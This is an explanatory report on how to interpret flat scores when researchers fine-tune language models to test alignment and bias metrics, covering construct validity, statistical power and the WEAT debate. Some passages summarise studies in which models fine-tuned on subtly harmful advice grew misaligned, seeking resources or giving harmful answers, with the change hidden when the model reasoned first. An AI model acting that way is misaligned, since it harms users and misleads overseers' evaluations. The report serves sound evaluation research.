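# Interpreting Null Results When Training Is Used to Test Alignment Metrics

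## Testing an alignment metric by changing the model

Developers and outside researchers judge language models partly by testing their behaviour. A test might estimate how often a model flatters its users, or how readily it helps someone plan a crime. The resulting score is an alignment metric, which is meant to show how strongly the model has some property that affects whether it acts as people want. Researchers cannot observe the property directly. They can only measure behaviour, such as the number of flattering answers a model gives to a set of questions, and those answers may also depend on how much the model knows or how the questions are worded.

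Researchers can test whether a metric tracks a property by deliberately changing that property. For example, they can train a model to be less sycophantic, then run the test again to see whether the score falls. If the score doesn't change, the metric may be bad, the training may have failed, or the test may have been too small to detect the change. Telling these explanations apart takes careful work, much of it before the experiment starts.

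In this report, a *construct* is the property a metric is supposed to measure, such as sycophancy or gender bias. A *metric* is a procedure that scores a model on the construct, usually a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model that should raise or lower the construct. Most interventions here are fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples).

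Most constructs have more parts than their names suggest. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a tendency to flatter and validate rather than inform. When people rated chatbot conversations for the study, their ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Training could plausibly reduce only uncritical agreement, so anyone who predicts that sycophancy will fall should specify which part.

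### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary is theirs. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the construct they are meant to measure. The term became standard through *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which dealt with traits that have no accepted measure to compare a test against. Anxiety is one example, since a test of it can't be checked against anything as definite as the later job performance an employer can use to check an aptitude test.

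Their worked example starts with a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. In the example, scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and patients with anxiety diagnoses score higher than other groups. Scores have almost no relation to social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

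Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations behind this reasoning a *nomological network*. It links constructs to each other and to things people can observe, and each link yields a prediction. A network for sycophancy might include the predictions that a sycophantic model abandons correct answers when a user objects, that it overpraises weak essays, and that neither habit is closely related to arithmetic skill. Another prediction might be that training on examples of polite disagreement makes the model less sycophantic. There is more reason to trust a metric when its scores match more of these predictions, particularly ones that differ from each other.

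The network has to be explicit enough for others to accept or reject it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not. Alignment researchers have the same problem with words like "harmlessness".

### Validity as a causal claim

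Much of the evidence in a nomological network is correlational, and correlation is weak evidence when the subjects are language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines statistical methods that infer a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so the "capabilities" these methods extract are often proxies for model size. The paper covers capability benchmarks, and alignment scores may depend less on size. Still, two alignment metrics could correlate across twenty models because both depend on something that increases with model size.

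*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter definition of validity that does not rely on such agreement. Under this definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the mercury expand. A reading that rose and fell with temperature for some unrelated reason would not meet it. On this view, validation research should study how the attribute affects the score, not how the attribute relates to other attributes.

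If validity is a causal relation, an experiment can test it by changing the attribute, holding as much else fixed as possible, and checking whether the score changes. Psychologists can rarely do this with a person's character, but AI researchers can routinely do something close to it by copying a model, fine-tuning the copy, and comparing the two. Both models have the same size, architecture and original training data, so none of these can explain a difference in score.

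Comparing a model before and after training also tests whether the metric can detect a change within a single model, which it must do if it is used to check whether safety training worked. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model of differences between individuals does not by itself support causal conclusions about any one individual. Similarly, an alignment metric might rank different companies' models sensibly but fail to register a change within one of them.

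Cronbach and Meehl, who took a broader view of validity, also favoured experiments where possible. They considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful evidence than a retest after uncontrolled events. In one of their examples, patients who had undergone brain surgery did badly on Porteus's maze test, but their scores on conventional verbal tests did not fall. Porteus concluded that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. That conclusion follows only if the surgery had damaged the patients' ability to plan. If it had not, the verbal scores may have been accurate.

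Fine-tuning can change a model's tone or general competence along with the construct the metric is meant to measure. A good experiment therefore compares the fine-tuned model with both the original model and a control that has had the same amount of neutral training.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a sycophancy benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions, each with one answer that counts as sycophantic. A model gives the sycophantic answer on 150 of them, or 30%. Researchers fine-tune it to be less sycophantic and predict that the figure will fall to 100 questions, or 20%. That 10-point fall is the *predicted change*, the difference that should appear if the metric is valid and the intervention worked. When they rerun the benchmark, the score barely changes.

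The interpretation of this result depends on whether sycophancy itself went down. The researchers cannot use the benchmark to determine that, because the benchmark is what they are testing. They need a separate measurement of sycophancy, known as a manipulation check. With that measurement, there are four possibilities.

| Did the independent check show a change in the construct? | Did the score change as predicted? | What the outcome suggests |
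|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The result supports the metric, provided the training changed little else that could move the score. |
| Yes | No | The result counts against the metric, provided the experiment could have registered the change. |
| No | Yes | The score probably responds to something other than the construct. |
| No | No | The intervention probably failed, so the metric has not had a real test. |

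Rehani and colleagues found that both behavior and metric changed, although they varied the chatbot's instructions and not its training. They used conversations in which a chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In an earlier study, people had seen the two kinds of chatbot as very different in agreement, validation and flattery. The flattering chatbots also scored higher on the new scale, as expected. This is modest support for the scale, because the earlier ratings measured many of the same qualities.

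*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the running example. It fine-tuned models on narrow examples of harmful behaviour, and their misalignment scores on a multiple-choice benchmark rose substantially. Earlier work had shown that this kind of training makes models misbehave much more widely. The evidence that the construct had changed came from that earlier work on other models, which is weaker than checking the fine-tuned models directly.

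*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example of the second row of the table. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice that was partly correct and partly subtly harmful. A set of 180 questions then tested for self-interest, meaning whether the model sought more resources or influence than its task needed. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the rate of aligned answers was only 1.2 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone. Taken by itself, this result suggests that the training had little effect on the model.

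The model had changed even though the score stayed flat. Readings of its internal activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off and asked the same fine-tuned model again, its aligned rate was 30.4 points below that of the correct-advice model. The flat score therefore belonged in the second row, but without the extra measurements it would have seemed to belong in the fourth.

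Whether the flat score discredits the questions depends on what they are meant to measure. The model did behave better with reasoning on, giving harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions, compared with 42% with reasoning off. The score was therefore accurate as a measure of how the model acts when it reasons first, but badly wrong as a measure of an underlying disposition that could surface in any setting.

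A score can also change when the construct it is meant to measure does not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning makes a model less able to recall facts or resist a misleading user, which would raise its measured misalignment without changing its disposition. To check for this, the researchers trained a matched control for each misaligned model, using the same settings but different training answers, and concluded that lost capability alone did not explain their results. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that if coaching raises test scores without changing schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

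### What a null result is

A *null result* is an experiment that did not detect the predicted change. It supports the claim that the model did not change only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a change that mattered. Researchers often overlook this condition and treat "we detected no change" as if it meant "there was no change."

Four statistical ideas help to tell the two apart. The first is the *standard error*, which is how far a score typically falls from its long-run value by chance alone. If the researchers in the running example had drawn 500 different questions of the same kind, the model would probably not have scored exactly 30% again. The standard error is about 2 percentage points if the questions are independent.

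A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, and for the original score it runs from about 26% to 34%. The interval for the change in score is more useful. If it runs from a 3-point fall to a 2-point rise, the result is strong evidence against the predicted 10-point fall. If it runs from a 12-point fall to a 9-point rise, the result is compatible with both the full predicted effect and no effect. Both results are null, but only the first provides much information about how the score changed.

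The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples. Two fine-tunes that differ only in their seed can score differently, so the score from a single fine-tune may be unrepresentative. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 602 runs, with five seeds for each smaller model but only one for the 70-billion-parameter models because of computing costs. The spread of effects across runs was often larger than the average effect.

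*Power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. An experiment with 80% power for a 10-point fall will miss such a fall one time in five. With 30% power, it will miss the fall 70% of the time, so a null result is likely whether or not the metric is good.

Kaplan's study shows how to report a null result along with these limits. The 95% interval for its 1.2-point shift ran from a 3.2-point fall to a 1.4-point rise, which allows for a small effect but not one near 30 points. Another of Kaplan's tests used only 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison, so finding no change on that test rules out very little.

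Few benchmarks come with this kind of information. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The second figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' questionnaire had no item on whether anyone had changed a model to see if the score changed with it.

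These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. They cover benchmarks of all kinds, about 8% of them on alignment, and exclude those that AI companies publish without peer review. Psychology has had several decades longer to validate its measures, but Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test them against a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. A team that tests an alignment metric by training will therefore often have to establish for itself how noisy the metric is, and may find no earlier evidence that the score has ever responded to the construct.

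## The argument from a missing change to an invalid metric

Suppose the sycophancy benchmark from the earlier example still gives 30% after fine-tuning, although the researchers predicted 20%. To get from that flat score to the conclusion that the benchmark does not measure sycophancy, they need an argument of roughly this form:

1. If a metric is valid, its score responds when its construct changes.
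2. The intervention changed the construct by at least a stated amount.
3. The intervention and the metric concern the same construct.
4. The score had room to move in the predicted direction.
5. The experiment could have detected the predicted change.
6. No such change appeared.
7. Therefore the metric is not valid.

If premises 1 to 6 are true, the metric is probably invalid, though not certainly, because an experiment with 95% power still misses one real change in twenty. The flat score supports only premise 6. The researchers need other evidence for the first five, and anyone who wants to keep the benchmark can reject one of those instead.

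### What a failed prediction refutes

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who worked around 1900, argued that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. A single hypothesis predicts nothing without further assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is wrong, but not which part.

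One of Duhem's examples was Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. If light was a stream of particles, as Newton had held, it should have travelled faster in water than in air, and if it was a wave, it should have travelled slower. Foucault found that it travelled slower, and some physicists concluded that light could not be made of particles. Duhem disagreed. The experiment refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole, which included assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and he thought physicists could have built a different particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of the others.

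It is sometimes right to keep a theory and blame an assumption instead. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, Adams and Leverrier blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet existed and it took general relativity to explain the orbit. Gershman (2019) treats the choice of what to blame as a problem of assigning credit, and points out that adding assumptions to rescue a theory, which psychologists usually regard as a flaw in human reasoning, can also lead to discoveries. After a null result, it is likewise reasonable to propose that the training failed, provided that somebody then checks whether it did.

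Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote out the logic for psychology. Let T be the theory under test, and let A₁ and A₂ be auxiliary assumptions, which are whatever else must hold for the prediction to follow. C is the clause "other things being equal", and E is the claim that the experimenters really did what they reported. In slightly simplified notation:

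- If T, A₁, A₂, C and E are all true, then O₁ will be followed by O₂.
- O₁ happened and O₂ did not.
- So T is false, or A₁ is false, or A₂ is false, or C is false, or E is false.

Meehl's illustration resembles a training experiment. A psychologist tests a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To make students anxious, the psychologist falsely tells them that they got an F on an exam. The students then make up stories about pictures, and the psychologist scores the stories for signs of wanting company. This design assumes that the bad news makes students anxious and that their stories reveal how much they want company. Meehl considered both assumptions arguably as doubtful as the theory. For example, the news may not make students anxious if they usually get As and don't believe the grade, or if they are used to getting Fs.

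In Meehl's example, the psychologist wants to test the theory about people, and the validity of the story test is an auxiliary assumption. With an alignment metric the roles are reversed, so the metric's validity is T and "this training makes models less sycophantic" is one of the A's. The logic is the same either way, so it doesn't favour blaming the metric. Cronbach and Meehl advised psychologists to compare the records of the theory and the test. A failed prediction counts mostly against the test if many varied results support the theory, and against the theory if the test has the stronger record. Few alignment metrics or fine-tuning recipes have a long enough record for this comparison to help much.

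The numbered list above omits the clause about other things being equal, which probably belongs there. Meehl's A student might react to the false grade with anger, and an angry student may tell unfriendly stories. The anger could then cancel out the effect of the anxiety, even though the manipulation worked as the psychologist intended. Similarly, fine-tuning might make a model less eager to agree with users but also damage its knowledge, so that it accepts some false claims because it no longer knows better. The model would then give fewer flattering answers and more ignorant ones, and the benchmark would count both as sycophantic. A control model given the same amount of neutral training would reveal the damage that any fine-tuning does, but not damage caused by the anti-sycophancy examples.

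Each additional assumption also lowers the chance that all of them are true. If four independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%. Meehl warned that the joint probability of the auxiliary assumptions can easily be lower than the probability of the theory, in which case a false auxiliary is a more likely explanation for the failed prediction than a false theory.

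Meehl treated low statistical power separately, although he granted that a philosopher might call it one more auxiliary. He compared it to a chemist testing for acids with papers from a jar, knowing that 40% of the papers will give the wrong answer. If the chemist tests 100 acids, 40 will fail the test for reasons that have nothing to do with the substances. Meehl was impatient with psychologists who worked this way, since they could usually fix the problem by adding subjects. AI researchers can also add benchmark questions cheaply, but extra fine-tuning runs cost more.

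### Must a valid metric respond?

There are at least two ways a reasonable metric can stay the same while its construct changes, even though Premise 1 looks true by definition, especially if validity is a causal relation.

The metric may cover only part of the construct. A benchmark that counts compliments, for example, could be a good measure of the obsequious part of sycophancy. If training taught a model to contradict users who are wrong but to keep praising them, the benchmark score should not change. The null result would show only that the label "sycophancy benchmark" is too broad.

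The other possibility is that the metric has a threshold. Suppose a benchmark records only the model's most likely answer. Training lowers the probability of the sycophantic answer to some question from 0.95 to 0.60. That is a large change, but the sycophantic answer is still the most likely one, so the benchmark records the same answer. If most questions are like this, the score will hardly change until further training pushes the probabilities below one half.

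Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they use questionnaires to find out whether patients are getting better. COSMIN, a panel that sets standards for such questionnaires, calls the ability to detect change over time *responsiveness*. According to *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, the panel agreed that responsiveness differs from validity only in that it concerns a change in score rather than a single score. *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, a reply to a critic, says that an instrument for measuring change should truly measure changes in its construct. Researchers usually have no perfect measure of change to compare the instrument with, so they have to test hypotheses instead, for example about how much more one group should change than another.

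This supports premise 1 but limits the conclusion to change scores. The metric may still rank different companies' models correctly, because their differences may be much larger than those a short fine-tune produces, and of a different kind.

A more defensible version of premise 1 would be that if the part of the construct that the metric covers changes by at least D, the score changes by at least d. Someone has to specify D and d. Meehl made the same demand of psychologists whose theories predicted only that two things would correlate. A theorist who, when pressed, says the correlation should be at least 0.35 has to treat a smaller one as strong evidence against the theory. A benchmark's developers would likewise have to state which behaviours it covers and how much its score should change when those behaviours change. If they state either only after seeing a flat score, they have learned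 something about their benchmark from the null result, but they have also made the claim of validity much harder to refute.

### How far a null should lower belief

Logic alone can't apportion the blame, but probabilities can at least say how much of it the metric should bear. Suppose the researchers are 70% confident at the outset that the metric is valid. If it is invalid, there is a 95% chance that they will detect no change, with false alarms making up the other 5%. They think there is a 70% chance that the training worked, and their experiment has 57% power. (The section on variation between fine-tuning seeds shows where this figure, and the 95% used below, come from.)

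If the metric is valid, they can still get a null in two ways:

- The training worked but the experiment missed the change: 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.301.
- The training failed, so there was no change to find: 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285.

The chance of a null with a valid metric is therefore 0.301 + 0.285 = 0.586. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the metric is valid after a null:

(0.70 × 0.586) ÷ (0.70 × 0.586 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.410 ÷ 0.695 ≈ 0.59

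So belief in the metric falls from 0.70 to 0.59, which is not much for an experiment that may have taken weeks.

Now suppose that an independent check has verified the training and that the experiment has 95% power. A valid metric would produce a null only 5% of the time:

(0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.035 ÷ 0.320 ≈ 0.11

In the weaker experiment, a null is 1.6 times as probable with an invalid metric as with a valid one. In the stronger experiment it is 19 times as probable. The same arithmetic covers the cases in between:

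| Belief in the metric after a null, starting from 0.70 | 57% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that the training worked | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Training verified | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Neither improvement helps much alone. A team that spends its whole budget on extra runs, without checking that the training worked, can get from 0.59 to 0.44, while one that checks the training but runs a small experiment gets to 0.51. Researchers have to make both improvements because either weakness is enough to explain a null result.

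The null result also lowers belief that the training worked. In the weaker experiment, this belief and belief in the metric both fall from 0.70 to 0.59, because they start at the same value and enter the calculation in the same way. With 95% power and unverified training, both fall to 0.44. This illustrates Duhem's problem, since the extra power gives stronger evidence that the metric or the training failed but doesn't help decide which.

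The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was in the metric beforehand. After the stronger experiment, someone who began 90% sure the metric was valid should still be 32% sure, while someone who began at 50% should be down to 5%. The two may well disagree about whether to keep using it.

Some philosophers doubt that calculations like this solve Duhem's problem. Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offered a different Bayesian one. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejected the Bayesian approach altogether. She observed that scientists often work out what to blame, and argued that they do it by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. The table fits her description of practice quite well. The 0.70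 that goes into it is a guess, which the calculation can't improve. The large drop comes from experimental work on the training and on the power of the test.

The table assumes premise 3. If the researchers are only 80% sure that the training and the metric concern the same construct, their belief that the metric is valid is 0.36 instead of 0.11, even after the stronger experiment. Checking the training does not help here, because the check may confirm a real change in a different construct.

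### Are they measuring the same bias?

A dispute about gender bias in word embeddings shows how much can depend on premise 3. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Most language software was built on embeddings before large language models became standard, and embeddings can absorb stereotypes from their training text.

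The usual measure of those stereotypes is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. One version compares career words, such as "salary" and "office", with family words, such as "wedding" and "parents". For each of these words *w*, it calculates

s(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to male words − average similarity of *w* to female words

The final score is an effect size:

(average *s* of the career words − average *s* of the family words) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over both lists

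A large positive score means that the career words lie closer to the male words than the family words do. Researchers used WEAT to judge whether they had removed bias from an embedding, assuming that lowering the score would make the finished software fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research confirming this assumption, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

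They did so by deliberately decreasing and increasing the bias. One method removed sentences from the training text. To debias an embedding, they removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper, and to "overbias" it, they removed sentences that went against the stereotype. The other method, an algorithm called Attract-Repel, adjusted the finished embedding. To debias it, the algorithm pulled pairs like "she" and "analyst" together and pushed pairs like "she" and "housekeeper" apart. To overbias it, the algorithm did the reverse. They applied both methods to two common types of embedding, word2vec and fastText.

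The researchers then put each altered embedding into a working system. Some systems did coreference resolution, which means deciding who a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested these on WinoBias, a set of English sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to someone with a stereotypically male or female job. The other systems detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For both tasks, the researchers measured application bias as the gap between groups in either precision (how many of the system's positive calls were right) or recall (how many of the true cases it found).

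They had to write new WEAT word lists for Spanish because the existing ones were translated from English. In those translations, nearly all the abstract nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, which distorts the similarities. They also wrote a test that uses names to measure bias against migrants.

If WEAT predicted application bias, each of the resulting scatterplots should have shown a clear positive correlation. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held regardless of the details:

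| Task | Kind of bias | Relation between WEAT and application bias |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Gender | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech | Gender | None overall; for recall, positive after Attract-Repel and negative after changes to the training text |
| Spanish hate speech | Gender | No positive correlation anywhere; moderate negative one for precision with fastText |
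| Spanish hate speech | Migrants | No overall trend; a few correlations in narrow conditions, some of them negative |

Unlike in the sycophancy example, the intervention changed the WEAT score, but the bias in the application did not reliably change with it. The inference is much the same, because two quantities that should have moved together did not. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that people should stop using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They had also confirmed that their methods rearranged the clusters of words in the embedding, which some other debiasing methods do not do. The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones, because there were fewer data points and it was hard to produce an even spread of bias.

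The argument is weakest in assuming that WEAT and the applications measured the same bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought that WinoBias was the closest possible match to WEAT, since both use common career words. Katô and Miyao (2024) disagreed in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. One WEAT test measures whether an embedding associates maths with boys and the arts with girls, while WinoBias tests whether a system treats physicians as men and secretaries as women. Both are gender biases, but an embedding could have a lot of one and little of the other.

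They repeated the English experiments with matched words. For WinoBias, they calculated WEAT with the stereotypically male and female jobs from its sentences, using 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. The correlations between WEAT and the WinoBias gap were between 0.83 and 0.91 for both fastText and word2vec. With the original WEAT words, they were between −0.22 and 0.11, and none was statistically significant.

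For WinoBias, this is more or less a complete reversal, but Katô and Miyao changed two things at once. Whether they measured WEAT with the job words or the original words, they debiased and overbiased the embeddings with an expanded version of the same list. The matched experiment therefore had a better-targeted intervention as well as a better-targeted metric, and the results do not show which mattered more. Either way, the original null result for WinoBias is evidence against using the standard word lists to measure bias about jobs, but it does not show that association scores are useless.

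Taking WEAT's words from the tweets did not make it a good predictor of performance gaps in hate speech detection. Its correlations with those gaps ranged from −0.23 to 0.33 across gender and race. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, so a hate speech detector depends on much more than the associations of single words. WinoBias, by contrast, tests which job a model links to which pronoun, which is close to what WEAT calculates.

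These remaining null results are not very informative, however. All eight correlations for precision and recall had the sign Katô and Miyao expected, although only one was statistically significant. With 45 embeddings, a test would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four. There may be a weak relationship that no study has had the statistical power to detect.

A metric can correlate highly with a bias and still be zero when the bias is present. The matched WEAT score tracked changes in the bias well, but when it was zero, which should mean no bias, the coreference systems still performed better on the stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Katô and Miyao advise against using WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias.

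### The choice of test sentences

A mismatch can arise even when the metric stays the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models trained, with and without debiasing, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They compared unfairness in the models' predictions with an internal metric that measured how easily gender could be extracted from the models' representations. The metric explained 57% of the variation in unfairness between models (r² = 0.567) when calculated on the biographies, but 2.5% when calculated for the same models on WinoBias sentences. A researcher who had tried only the WinoBias sentences would have reported a null result and might well have blamed the metric.

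The data used to measure unfairness matter too. In the same work, Orgad and Belinkov tested a classifier on the original biographies, where, for example, over 90% of the nurses are women, and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. For each occupation they calculated the gap in precision between the sexes, and correlated it with the share of women in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 and −0.89 on the balanced ones. In this case, the direction of the classifier's gender bias depends on the test set, so a prediction about how that bias should change is ambiguous unless it specifies the test set.

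Later researchers have designed studies to avoid the mismatch. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) uses a single measure for both sides: how much more often a language model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she". The researchers applied it to four large models, first using the probabilities each model gave to possible continuations of a sentence, and then using its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model. That is higher than any correlation in the embedding studies, but much of it may come from using the same measure and the same WinoBias sentences twice. The result is also purely correlational, as Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge. They compared occupations within a model and did not test what happens when a model is trained to be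 less biased.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did make that kind of intervention on three open language models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained the models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan. Scores on tests of stereotyping fell, and the models then made fairer predictions in most settings on datasets on topics such as credit and employment, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that reducing measured stereotypes can make decisions fairer. It doesn't show that the standard WEAT lists are valid, because they did not use those lists, and their training questions about loans were unusually close in subject to the decisions they tested.

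## Statistical power and benchmark noise

Even when the training and the metric concern the same construct, a score can look flat because the experiment was too noisy to register a real change. Premise 5 in the argument above assumes that this did not happen, and researchers can check it with some arithmetic. The simplest case has two fixed models, the original and one fine-tuned copy, which answer the same questions. (A second copy, trained with a different seed, would probably score differently again, but that is a separate problem.)

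### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the choice of questions, because fine-tuning may affect some questions more than others. A different set of 500 might show a larger or smaller drop.

The models' answers are also partly random. A language model usually picks each word by chance from a set of likely ones, so the same model may flatter a user on one attempt and not on the next.

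Finally, when the answers are free text, a person or another language model has to decide which ones are sycophantic, and these graders make mistakes. Random mistakes add noise to the score, but consistent mistakes are worse because they can shrink the change the experiment is trying to detect.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used millions of answers to compare the noise from questions with the noise from answers. When two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Researchers can reduce this noise by asking each question repeatedly, which is easier than writing more questions. On most benchmarks, the noise level was also similar for every pair of models, so researchers can often estimate it from old results before training.

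Most people want to generalise from these 500 questions to others of the same kind, so the choice of questions matters. Someone who only wants to know whether the score on these particular 500 changed can ignore that choice.

### The minimum detectable effect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) ÷ δ²

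The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of independent questions.
- δ is the true difference in average score that the researchers want to detect.
- α is the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, usually 5%.
- β is the chance of missing a true difference of δ, usually 20%, which makes the power 80%.
- z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, so z(0.025) = 1.96 and z(0.20) = 0.84.
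- ω² is the noise from the questions. Each model has a long-run average score on each question, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' averages.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise from the answers, meaning how much each model's score on a question varies when it answers again, averaged over the questions.
- K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers that the researchers collect from each model per question.

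Researchers who use an existing benchmark can't choose n, so they turn the formula round to find the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that they would detect with the chosen power:

δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × √((ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and with the usual settings the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of results to pass it.

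In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark has 198 questions, ω² is 1/9, and σ² is 1/6 for each model. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers per question it is 7.5. Further answers help little, because even an unlimited number would only bring it down to about 6.6 points. After that, only more questions help. (The 1/9 looks like a slip. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which would make the two figures 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

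For questions with one-word answers, researchers can avoid answer noise altogether by measuring the probability the model assigns to the sycophantic answer. This also detects a fall in that probability from 0.95 to 0.60, which a benchmark that records only the most likely answer would miss. This method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is a poor way to reduce benchmark noise. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise give the sycophantic answer 60% of the time gives it every time. Miller shows that this rounding can triple the variance between questions.

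### The running example

Suppose that each model answers each of the 500 sycophancy questions once, and that the two models differ on 100 of them, or 20%. The difference in score is +1 or −1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.20. This figure already includes ω² and both σ² terms, since a single answer can't show whether a model's tendencies changed or it just happened to answer differently. The rest is short:

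- standard error = √(0.20 ÷ 500) = 0.02, or 2 points
- minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points

The researchers predicted a 10-point drop. If it is real, they have a better than 99% chance of detecting it.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) stresses that the noise in this kind of comparison depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is. If the researchers ignored which questions the models disagreed on and compared only their percentage scores, the standard error would be about 2.9 points and the minimum detectable effect about 8 points.

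McNemar's test, a common choice for such data, uses only the questions on which the answers differ and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other. If 100 of 500 answers changed, a 10-point drop would mean 75 changes away from sycophancy and 25 towards it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used this test to look for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. Its 2,500 loan applications were enough to detect that one model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A benchmark with 500 questions and 100 changed answers would probably have missed an effect of that size.

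### When the standard error is too small

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Some benchmarks include many questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. Miller calculated standard errors for three benchmarks with and without correcting for this dependence. The corrected standard error was 1.1 times the uncorrected one for one benchmark, 1.9 times for another and 3 times for DROP, a reading test.

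Those ratios are for a single model's score, and the ratio for a difference between two models may be smaller. But suppose the 500 sycophancy questions were variations on a few dozen scenarios, and the true standard error was 6 points instead of 2. The minimum detectable effect would be almost 17 points, and the researchers would miss a real 10-point drop about 60% of the time.

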